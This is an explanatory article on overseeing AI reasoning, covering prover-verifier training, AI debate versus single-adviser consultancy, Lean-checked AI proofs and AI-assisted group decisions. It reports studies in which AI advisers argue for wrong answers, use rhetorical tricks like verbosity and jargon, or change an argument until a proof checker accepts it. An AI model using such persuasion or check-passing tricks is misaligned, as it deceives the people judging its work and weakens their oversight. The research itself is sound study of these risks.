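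One remedy is to train AI systems to write arguments that are easier to check. In prover-verifier training, as OpenAI researchers described it in 2024, one model (the prover) normally earns rewards only for correct solutions that a smaller model (the verifier) accepts, whereas training on approval alone can also reward convincing errors. The prover is sometimes told to pass off wrong solutions instead, and the verifier learns to distinguish them from correct ones. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that the improved clarity carries over to human readers. However, the training can reduce accuracy somewhat, and someone has to know the right answers to the training problems, which is much easier in school maths than in health policy.

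Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of debate, between a prover and an estimator. It works as follows.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states how likely it thinks the claim is to be true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few smaller claims that together would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
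4. If the prover called the earlier probability too high or too low, it gains points when the new probabilities bear this out and loses them when they point the other way.
5. The prover picks a smaller claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the two repeat the process from step 2.
6. When a claim is simple enough, a person judges it, and that judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities in the final scoring.

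The estimator can reject a dishonest argument without finding the flaw. Suppose a dishonest prover divides its case into ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can assign each claim a 90% chance of being true and still consistently judge the overall conclusion false, because it gives no chance to all ten being true. To gain points, the prover would have to show that one of those 90% estimates is off, which it can't do without locating the flaw.

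However, the estimator can also defeat some sound arguments by expressing doubt about many small claims. An honest prover can therefore be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. In a stable argument, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is fairly small. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 20 steps that must all hold, ρ is 20. A 1% doubt about each step could then become a 20% doubt about the conclusion, so the procedure may reject the chain even if every step is correct.

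For now this is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not test it on people. Three of the authors later found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper.

### A proof that a computer checked

Mathematicians can now have a computer look for such errors. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked down to the basic rules of logic. Lean is a popular language for writing such proofs, and a small program called a kernel checks every step. People used to write these proofs by hand, and a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

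The most striking case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no paper for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

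A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled it, and several independently written kernels had accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the release, Anthropic researchers posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed all six kernels in five hours.

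Computers took hours to confirm an answer that mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years, an extreme example of the gap between checking and solving. Nobody had to trust Claude or Alpöge, know how Claude had found the argument, judge how persuasive it was, or even understand it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, 265 pages long by 22 November, still depended on 13 unproved statements.

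### What people still have to check

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example on his Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is subtly wrong, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

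That slip would soon come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement. A formal statement that is true but much weaker than the intended one is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). This version used subtraction that never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 counts as 0. That made 3 + 3 pass as a solution for 20 and for every larger even number. All six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement was true as written.

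Such gaps also occur without any intent to mislead. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems among them that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader could easily assume so. The Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because experts had already written and vetted a formal statement of it in Lean's library. For other results, the statement alone can depend on thousands of lines of definitions that somebody has to read.

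A formal proof may also differ from the written argument that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The AI that translates a written proof into Lean may change the argument until it passes Lean's check. The theorem can still be true, but the computer has then checked a different argument from the one people read. Similarly, an AI may give a sound rationale for an answer it reached in another way.

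The kernel itself can have faults. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Lean's kernel accepted an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of a famous conjecture in July 2026. An outdated version of a second kernel accepted it too, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the report. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean now comes with four extra kernels, including one with a formal proof that it is consistent if ordinary set theory is.

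*Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) points out that for someone who hasn't studied the proof, believing a Lean result is still basically an appeal to authority. But this authority is better than one expert's word, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check.

### Why a drug decision is not a theorem

A kernel checks only whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The Riemann proof needs three axioms that mathematicians already accept, while the case for a drug may need dozens of premises about trials, side effects, prices and one particular patient. A kernel cannot check whether a trial was conducted honestly. Someone could write the case in Lean, with every premise listed as an assumption, and a computer could confirm that the conclusion follows. That would expose hidden assumptions, but the panel would still have to decide whether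 to believe them.

Most practical arguments also don't prove their conclusions in the mathematical sense. Adding a premise never invalidates a proof, but learning that a patient has kidney disease can overturn a good argument for prescribing a drug even though all the argument's premises are still true. And if experts can misstate a theorem that fits on one line, formalizing "the benefits outweigh the risks" or "the defendant acted reasonably" will be much harder. People would disagree about any formal definition for the same reasons they disagree about the case.

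A computer can check parts of such arguments, such as whether a patient meets written eligibility rules or whether the total cost follows from the price and the dose. Tools can make the rest of the reasoning easier to inspect. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that displays an AI's reasoning as a tree of topics. Users can edit or delete branches, and the AI pauses to ask about facts it would otherwise assume. Sixteen people tried it on decisions with uncertain trade-offs. They said it made them more aware of the AI's assumptions than a simpler display did, and more confident in their final decisions. Since those decisions had no known right answers, the study can't show whether the extra confidence was justified.

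## Does hearing AI arguments on both sides help?

A hospital panel that can't check every step of an AI's case for a drug could ask a second AI to argue against the drug. Each AI would then have a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the panel would only have to decide which made the better case.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this kind of contest as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two AIs argue, a person picks the winner, and the AIs learn from the result. After training, the system can simply answer questions without holding a debate. A panel that reads the debate itself uses the idea differently, as help with a decision, but the steps are the same:

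1. Both AIs receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information.
5. One AI's win is the other's loss, so each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

In one example, one AI recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. Bali's warmer weather counts in its favour, but the first AI objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because each AI has picked the point most likely to change the outcome.

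A formula makes the advantage over a single AI more precise. Suppose first that only one AI speaks. It wins if ∃x H(q, x) = 1, meaning that for the question q there is some statement x that convinces the reviewer. With an opponent, it can be sure of winning only if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

meaning that some statement x convinces the reviewer whatever the opponent's reply y. A misleading case for a drug may pass the first test and fail the second, because a good opponent would mention the trial that the case left out. Each further round adds another statement and another set of possible replies. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters and enough rounds, a reviewer who can do only quick checks could settle much harder problems than by judging one AI's answers. (In the language of computer science, debate covers the class PSPACE, while direct judging covers only NP.)

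The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim, which may hold in some settings and not in others. It fails if the opponent can't find the flaw in a false argument, as with the obfuscated arguments described earlier, or if the opponent points out the flaw and the reviewer isn't convinced.

### An adviser who is wrong half the time

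To find out whether the opponent helps, researchers need something to compare a debate with. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual comparison, consultancy, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. It works as follows:

1. The reviewer sees a question and two possible answers, one right and one wrong.
2. The researchers pick one of the answers at random and tell an adviser to argue for it.
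3. The adviser makes its case and the reviewer asks questions, for one or more rounds.
4. The reviewer chooses an answer.

The random choice makes the adviser wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues wanted to match the starting odds of a debate, where either side is equally likely to have the right answer. They also wanted to imitate the worst result of training on human approval, a system that argues just as hard for false answers as for true ones.

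Consultancy is easy to beat because someone who always agrees with the consultant will be right only 50% of the time. The same habit would make them right 90% of the time if they had an adviser that was right that often. A procedure that beats consultancy may therefore still be worse than listening to a good adviser. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak comparison for this reason.

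According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is like a consultancy reviewer. The exchange has the same form, but the odds that the answer is correct are usually different. A panel reading a case commissioned by a drug's manufacturer is much closer to a consultancy than a panel reading the rationale of a system with a good record.

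The early experiments mostly used science-fiction stories that reviewers could not read. Debaters and advisers could read the stories and show reviewers short, software-verified quotations. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from a university debating team, to argue and review. Reviewers chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 did the arguing, the difference disappeared.

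*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find an advantage for debate when the debaters were AI models. People were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy with a single AI adviser, and 60% with no help. Even an adviser that was wrong half the time raised accuracy by 18 points, which suggests that the genuine quotations accounted for much of the gain. When AI models gave the verdicts, more persuasive debaters made those verdicts more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate.

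Kenton and colleagues also used AI models as stand-ins for human reviewers, on nine sets of questions. Debate led to better verdicts than consultancy on all nine. Compared with letting the reviewer answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text the reviewer couldn't see. When the debaters and the reviewer had the same information, the results were mixed, with small gains at best.

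### Claims about COVID-19

People who decide real questions usually have opinions before they read anything. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore chose 68 reviewers from 650 candidates, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The reviewers judged whether claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles. GPT-4o was given relevant sources to cite and argued for one side or both over three rounds, and reviewers could ask it questions.

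Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the 448 consultancy sessions. The final gap of 10 points was statistically significant. Within the consultancies, results varied widely depending on whether the adviser was right and whether the reviewer had been right beforehand.

| Reviewer's first answer | Adviser argued for | Sessions | Reviewer right afterwards |
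|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

When a wrong adviser contradicted a correct reviewer, the reviewer gave up the right answer about half the time. Reviewers with mainstream beliefs did worst, with only 39.5% still right afterwards, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Advisers were more persuasive when they were right, changing the minds of 75% of the people they contradicted, compared with 51% when they were wrong. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but at least half of the reviewers gave way whether the adviser was right or wrong.

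Debate improved accuracy more among reviewers with mainstream beliefs than among sceptics. Mainstream reviewers were right 71.1% of the time after a debate and 55.9% after a consultancy, a significant difference. Among sceptics, the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, which was not a significant difference according to the main text (p = 0.2, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five). A figure caption gives p < 0.01 for the sceptics' gap, but a simple test on the session counts gives about 0.3, so the main text's value is more plausible. The evidence that debate helped one group more than the other was also weak (p = 0.13).

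Each reviewer took part in several sessions, so the sessions were not independent. The reported averages of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates per person imply that only about 51 of the 68 reviewers took part in debates, so the two conditions did not have quite the same participants.

Debate also improved calibration. Reviewers' stated confidence had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard a single adviser. Someone who gave every claim a 50% chance of being true would score 0.25, so reviewers did only slightly better than that after a debate, and worse after a consultancy.

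### Unfamiliar technologies

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics on which most people have only weak opinions. Reviewers chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government had funded research into such flights and concluded that they weren't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one or both statements over three rounds, with a limit of 100 words per turn in the debates. Each reviewer took part in only one session, so nothing they learned in one debate could affect another.

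| | People | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

The improvement after debates was significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Consultancy did not improve accuracy but raised confidence more than debate did. (In the same project, small groups that voted after a debate reached somewhat higher accuracy.)

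The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because of the study's design. Carro and colleagues first asked people about each subject in general, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist, and then made sure that roughly half of each group held the false general belief. In the debate group, people with the false belief got only 20% of the specific questions right at first. Fewer people in the consultancy group held the false belief, and those who did got 37.5% right at first.

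Low initial accuracy leaves more room for improvement. It also produces some improvement by chance, because the accuracy of people who guess twice drifts towards 50%. But if everyone had been guessing, right and wrong answers would have changed equally often. Instead, 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. The debates therefore probably gave people useful information.

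Still, a before-and-after comparison can show only that people were more often right after the debate, not that they needed to hear two opposing sides. A short encyclopaedia article might have helped as much, and neither Carro nor Rahman tested a group that read one. The consultancy group also answered the question twice but did not become more accurate, which helps to rule out the possibility that answering again was enough to improve accuracy.

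The two groups don't make a good direct comparison, though. They began with different knowledge, and the debate group read a finished debate while the consultancy group chatted with an adviser. The debate group was also paid more on average, about £17 an hour compared with £11.50. Its final accuracy was 8.9 points higher, but the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points. That final accuracy, 57.6%, also isn't clearly better than chance.

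The debate group's low starting score exaggerates its gain but also lowers its final score. Comparing people who began with the same answer largely avoids both problems. The next table makes this comparison for both experiments, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | Started right, ended wrong | Started wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman: debate | 15% (43 of 283) | 45% (74 of 165) |
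| Rahman: consultancy | 31% (85 of 275) | 46% (79 of 173) |
| Carro: debate | 11% (4 of 38) | 35% (19 of 54) |
| Carro: consultancy | 44% (18 of 41) | 41% (16 of 39) |

In both experiments, debates corrected mistaken reviewers about as often as a single adviser did, or slightly less often. Debate's advantage was that far fewer of the reviewers who were right to begin with changed to the wrong answer. An opposing AI seems to have mainly protected reviewers from being misled. That could be very useful for a panel whose members already lean the right way if someone sends them a persuasive case for the wrong drug.

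Carro's experiment may have made lying unusually hard. The researchers required the AI arguing for a false statement to stay consistent with the false general belief, so it sometimes had to deny that a well-documented technology existed, which its opponent could rebut with an example such as the Concorde. A misleading argument for a real drug would rarely have such an obvious weakness.

### When style affects the verdict

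An AI arguing for the wrong answer may sound more impressive than an honest opponent with better evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using detective stories with known solutions. Each of 369 people read one debate, without seeing the story, and decided which of two suspects was guilty. One AI accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent person whom many readers of the original story had suspected. Both could interpret the facts of the story but not invent new ones.

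In most of the debates, one side used a style designed to exploit a weakness in human judgment. The four styles were anchoring (relying on the influence of first impressions), verbosity, jargon and logical fallacies. The researchers gave each style to the truthful side in some debates and to the false side in others, so they could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

Overall, using one of these styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If reviewers would otherwise split evenly, a side that alone used one of the styles would win about 59% of verdicts. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and none was statistically significant. Fewer people saw each style, so the experiment can't establish which of the four worked.

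The 8.6 points may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Liu and colleagues first tried the debates on six AI models, and kept a version only if the style changed at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. Also, only one side in each debate used the style. In practice both AIs might use it, and some of the effect might cancel out, though that would not help much if one AI were better at rhetoric.

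Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side, which accused the real culprit, spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but there were only four mystery stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The gap could therefore mean that the two stories in which it spoke first were easier to solve.

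If the groups were of similar size, the two figures imply an overall accuracy of about 52%, hardly better than guessing. Reviewers in Khan's experiment, who also couldn't read the story, were right 88% of the time. The two tasks differed in many ways, but it seems especially relevant that Khan's debaters could often settle a question by showing a genuine passage, whereas Liu's mostly offered rival interpretations of facts that fitted both suspects. Liu and colleagues did not test people without a debate, so reviewers might have done even worse alone.

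The 88 participants who correctly said which side had used the style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have protected them, but the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so people may also have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Participants who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their decision were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave an explanation. This too is only a correlation, but asking reviewers to list the physical evidence before they decide would be an easy way to test whether considering it improves accuracy.

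### When the AI is usually right

All of these experiments gave the right and wrong answers equal support. An AI that gives its own honest answer is usually right more than half the time, and its users generally know this. Recchia and colleagues tried to recreate that situation in their first study. They asked 192 people four questions each, on law, medicine and Lojban, much as in their second study. Participants could question a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 whose own answers were right on exactly three of the four. Half of the participants first read an AI-written argument for each of the two possible answers.

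Participants were right 55% of the time before they got help and 71% afterwards, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always adopting the model's own answer. Those who read arguments for both answers scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference in improvement was not significant. The two-sided arguments did help on questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

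Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had contradicted its earlier answer and argued for the right one during the conversation, so success there did not mean that people had seen through a bad argument.

Reading both arguments made people more cautious about the model's answer. After the conversation, the odds they gave to that answer had roughly tripled on average, compared with a fivefold increase among people who had not read the arguments. Caution helps when the model is wrong, but this model was right in three cases out of four. People who had not read both arguments had better Brier scores (0.329 against 0.376), largely because they deferred confidently to the model. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply to simple procedures like this one and provide little evidence about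 longer debates, in which the AIs answer each other.

Recchia and colleagues did not find that the two-sided arguments made people less accurate when the model was right. Kenton and colleagues did find a drop in accuracy in such cases, in longer debates with AI models as reviewers. They let one AI choose which answer to defend, and compared how well it convinced reviewers with and without an opponent. Without an opponent, it was equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made reviewers slightly less accurate when the AI had chosen the right answer and much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one.

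### The cost of false balance

Suppose a panel asks an AI to argue both sides of whether antibiotics cure the common cold. The AI can write two fluent pages for each side, although viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Someone who knows no medicine may conclude that experts are divided. This is false balance, in which equal space makes a very improbable answer look like a serious rival to a very probable one. The panel also doesn't learn the AI's own opinion, which would have been useful evidence.

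Whether two sides help overall depends on how often the AI would have been right alone. Let p be that share. Let g be the accuracy that reviewers gain from hearing the other side when the AI is wrong, and ℓ the accuracy they lose when it is right. Hearing both sides improves overall accuracy if

(1 − p)g > pℓ.

In Rahman's data, reviewers were correct 84% of the time after hearing only an adviser that was right, 37% after hearing only one that was wrong, and 70% after a debate. Debate therefore gained 33 points compared with a wrong adviser and lost 14 compared with a right one. These rough figures imply that debate is better than a single adviser only if that adviser is right less than about 70% of the time. Most of the loss came from reviewers who had started out wrong. A right adviser corrected 75% of them, while a debate corrected only 45%, because they also heard the argument for the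 wrong answer.

The 70% threshold is only an illustration. Reviewers would probably trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right, which would make them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The threshold would also differ for other questions and stronger AIs. But the example shows how debate could win clearly in Rahman's experiment and still be the wrong choice for a panel with a very reliable AI.

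Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, a debate would prevent about 3.3 errors per 100 decisions and cause about 12.4. It would still be worthwhile if each error it prevented did about four times as much harm as each one it caused. A panel might reasonably hold a debate before approving a treatment with irreversible side effects, but not for routine prescriptions.

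Hearing both sides is most useful when the reviewer has little reason to trust a single adviser, such as when a manufacturer commissioned the case, and when the debaters can produce evidence that the reviewer can check. It is also less likely to mislead on questions of value, where informed people disagree and a one-sided case would hide that disagreement.

On factual questions, a panel could avoid some of the false balance by asking which answer the AI favours and how often it has been right on similar questions. The panel could then use the opposing case to test that answer. But this may not be enough. Recchia's participants knew the model was right most of the time, and reading both arguments still made them less willing to follow it.

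## Do groups weigh AI arguments better than individuals?

A hospital panel may catch a flaw in an AI's argument for a drug that a lone reviewer would miss, because members who notice it can persuade or outvote the others. But this works only if the members make different mistakes, and reading the same AI argument can lead them all to make the same one.

### Many votes, one source

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers. Each member is right with the same probability p, and the members' mistakes are independent, so one person's error says nothing about whether another will err. If the number of members n is odd, the majority is right with probability

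M(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if p is above one half, M rises as the group grows and approaches certainty. Reviewers who are each right 60% of the time form a majority that is right 71% of the time with seven members and about 98% with 101. Below one half the effect reverses. Seven reviewers who are each right 40% of the time form a majority that is right only 29% of the time.

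Now suppose everyone reads the same AI argument, which is right 80% of the time. Someone who has read it is right 80% of the time when the argument is right and 30% when it is wrong. Each reviewer's accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70%, up from 60%. The group's accuracy is

0.8 × M(n, 0.8) + 0.2 × M(n, 0.3),

which for seven members is 0.8 × 0.967 + 0.2 × 0.126, or about 80%.

| Members | No AI | One AI argument for everyone | A separate AI argument for each member |
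|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 7 | 71% | 80% | 87% |
| 17 | 80% | 81% | 96% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | over 99.9% |

The shared argument helps the individual and the panel of seven, but it makes the group of 101 wrong ten times as often. The majority in a group that large almost always sides with the AI, so it is wrong when the AI is wrong. The argument stops helping somewhere between 17 and 19 members. This happens even though the correlation between any two members' mistakes in this example is only 0.19, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

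The last column assumes that each member gets an argument from a different AI and that the AIs make independent mistakes. Real models learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes probably overlap, and a panel that used different AIs would get results between those in the last two columns.

The example also assumes that members are equally good, vote without talking, and share no source of error except the argument. The last assumption is the least realistic, since cancer specialists who trained on the same textbooks and read the same file share some mistakes before any AI is involved. A real group of 101 would not reach 98%, so a shared AI argument would reduce its accuracy by less than the table suggests. The accuracy figures for readers of right and wrong arguments are more realistic, since they are fairly close to those for people who heard a single adviser in the COVID-19 experiment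 by Rahman and colleagues.

A large group's accuracy depends heavily on whether a wrong argument makes the typical reviewer less than 50% likely to be right. If reviewers in the example were right 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, the group of 101 would be right 83% of the time overall. If they were right 55% of the time in those cases, the group would be right 97% of the time overall. A modest improvement in individual checking could make a big difference to a large group if it raised most members' accuracy in those cases from below 50% to above it.

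A shared source also makes agreement look like better evidence than it is. If each of the seven panel members is right 70% of the time and all of them vote for the AI's conclusion, the chance that the panel is right would be 99.7% if their votes were independent. In the example it is 91%, because the same argument may have misled them all.

Discussion could help a seven-person panel catch more of an AI's mistakes than voting would. If each member has a 30% chance of reaching the right answer when the AI is wrong, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.7⁷, or 92%. If that person could always convince the rest, the panel would catch 92% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 13% by majority vote. Whether discussion helps in practice depends on whether members who are right persuade those who are wrong more often than the reverse.

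### Voting and talking after an AI debate

Carro and colleagues, who found that people judged claims about unfamiliar technologies better after reading an AI debate, also studied group voting and discussion. For voting, they reanalysed the individual votes of 216 people who had judged debates in three of their experiments. They sorted these people into 72 artificial groups of three who had read the same debate, then counted each group's votes by simple majority and again with more weight for confident voters. For discussion, they used real conversations. In one experiment, small groups of people chatted by text for three to ten minutes, with a researcher as neutral coordinator. In another, each person chatted with two AI models, each arguing for a different answer.

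| | Size | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The gains from voting were the largest in the project and were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for both kinds of voting). But the tests compared votes before and after the debate, not groups with individuals. After the debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, hardly more often than individual reviewers in the pooled data (about 61%).

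Voting seemed to improve accuracy so much because majorities magnify individual gains. The same 216 people improved by 13 percentage points as individuals, since 43 of them switched to the right answer and 15 to the wrong one. When people are right about half the time, Condorcet's formula turns each point of individual improvement into about 1.5 points for a majority of three. It therefore predicts a gain of 19.5 points for the groups, and the actual gain was 19.4. People had learned something from the debate, but voting didn't make them better at evaluating arguments.

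Weighting votes by confidence added very little. It gave the right answer in two more groups than a simple majority did, both before and after the debate. Confidence may be informative here, since 74% of people who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right. But it became less useful in the discussions among people, where average confidence rose from 66 to 71 while accuracy stayed the same. A group that weights votes this way should probably record everyone's confidence before the discussion starts.

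Discussion changed few minds. Of the 127 people who talked to one another, 13 changed their answer, six to the right one and seven to the wrong one. Those who were right had no visible advantage in persuading the others. However, these were short chats between strangers who didn't know the subjects and had all just read the same debate. A panel with a pharmacist and a kidney specialist has more knowledge to share.

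A shared false belief can also lead a majority to the wrong answer. In half of the groups, most members began with a false general belief about the technology. Debate helped these groups, which voted for the right answer 19% of the time beforehand and 42% afterwards, but they were still wrong more often than right. It also helped the other groups, which went from 67% to 83%.

### Panels made of AI models

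Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI reviewers, but the results are poor evidence about people because the researchers had instructed the models to hold true or false beliefs.

Copies of a single model tended to conform. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, copies that finished the debate in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% for copies in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority gave way 54% of the time and the panel's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Minority copies were more likely to abandon a right answer (26%) than to correct a wrong one (18%).

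Panels of seven drawn from five models did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%. The researchers also gave these models different demographic identities, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models alone. Expanding the panels from three members to seven did not significantly change final accuracy. This fits the jury theorem, since extra copies of one model add votes but few independent judgments.

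### When each member knows something different

Discussion should be most useful when members know different relevant facts. On a hospital panel, the pharmacist may know that a drug interacts with the patient's heart medicine, while the nurse knows that the patient lives too far away for weekly infusions. Psychologists study this situation with the hidden-profile task, in which each member gets only some of the facts and the best option becomes clear only when members combine them. Groups often fail to find it because they spend their time on facts everybody already has, quiet members don't share theirs, and the group settles on an early favourite before examining the alternatives.

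An AI facilitator might help by drawing out the missing facts. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested one with groups that chose a candidate for a professorship. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had groups choose a host city for a sporting event. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had groups decide how to divide a charitable donation, a task with no hidden facts and no right answer.

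| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues | Parisi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 138 groups of three | 281 groups of five | 293 groups of three |
| Where members' own facts pointed | To three different candidates, one of them the best | All to the same wrong city | No right answer |
| AI facilitator | GPT-5, when it judged that a message would help | GPT-4o, every 90 seconds and when addressed | Mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash, when it judged that a message would help |
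| What it did | Summarised, prompted quiet members, argued for a rival candidate | Drew out facts, kept track of pros and cons | Summarised, or stepped in when the discussion went wrong |
| Main result | Correct decisions rose from 32.6% to 56.5% | More facts shared, decisions no better | No significant change in agreement |

These experiments show what happens when an AI takes part in a group's discussion. None of them gave a group a finished AI argument that might be wrong, which is what a panel would be given.

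In their experiment, Córdova and colleagues gave members sheets that rated each candidate as average, good or exceptional on several attributes. According to the instructions, the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone saw the same four attributes, and each member also saw two that nobody else did. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each member could see.

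| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second member | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third member | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All facts together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Some groups had no facilitator, some had an AI that wrote to the whole group, and the rest had an AI that wrote to each member privately. After every new message, one copy of GPT-5 scored how useful a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or an objection would be. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, another copy wrote the message. The AI knew a candidate's rating only if a member mentioned it in the chat.

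All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator and in 26 of 46 with either version of the AI. The difference was significant when the researchers combined the two versions (p = 0.009). Under this measure, a group with two right votes and one wrong vote counts as a failure. Groups with the AI were also much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may have come from persuading the last member to join a correct majority. That would help a jury that must be unanimous but wouldn't change the decision of a panel that decides by majority.

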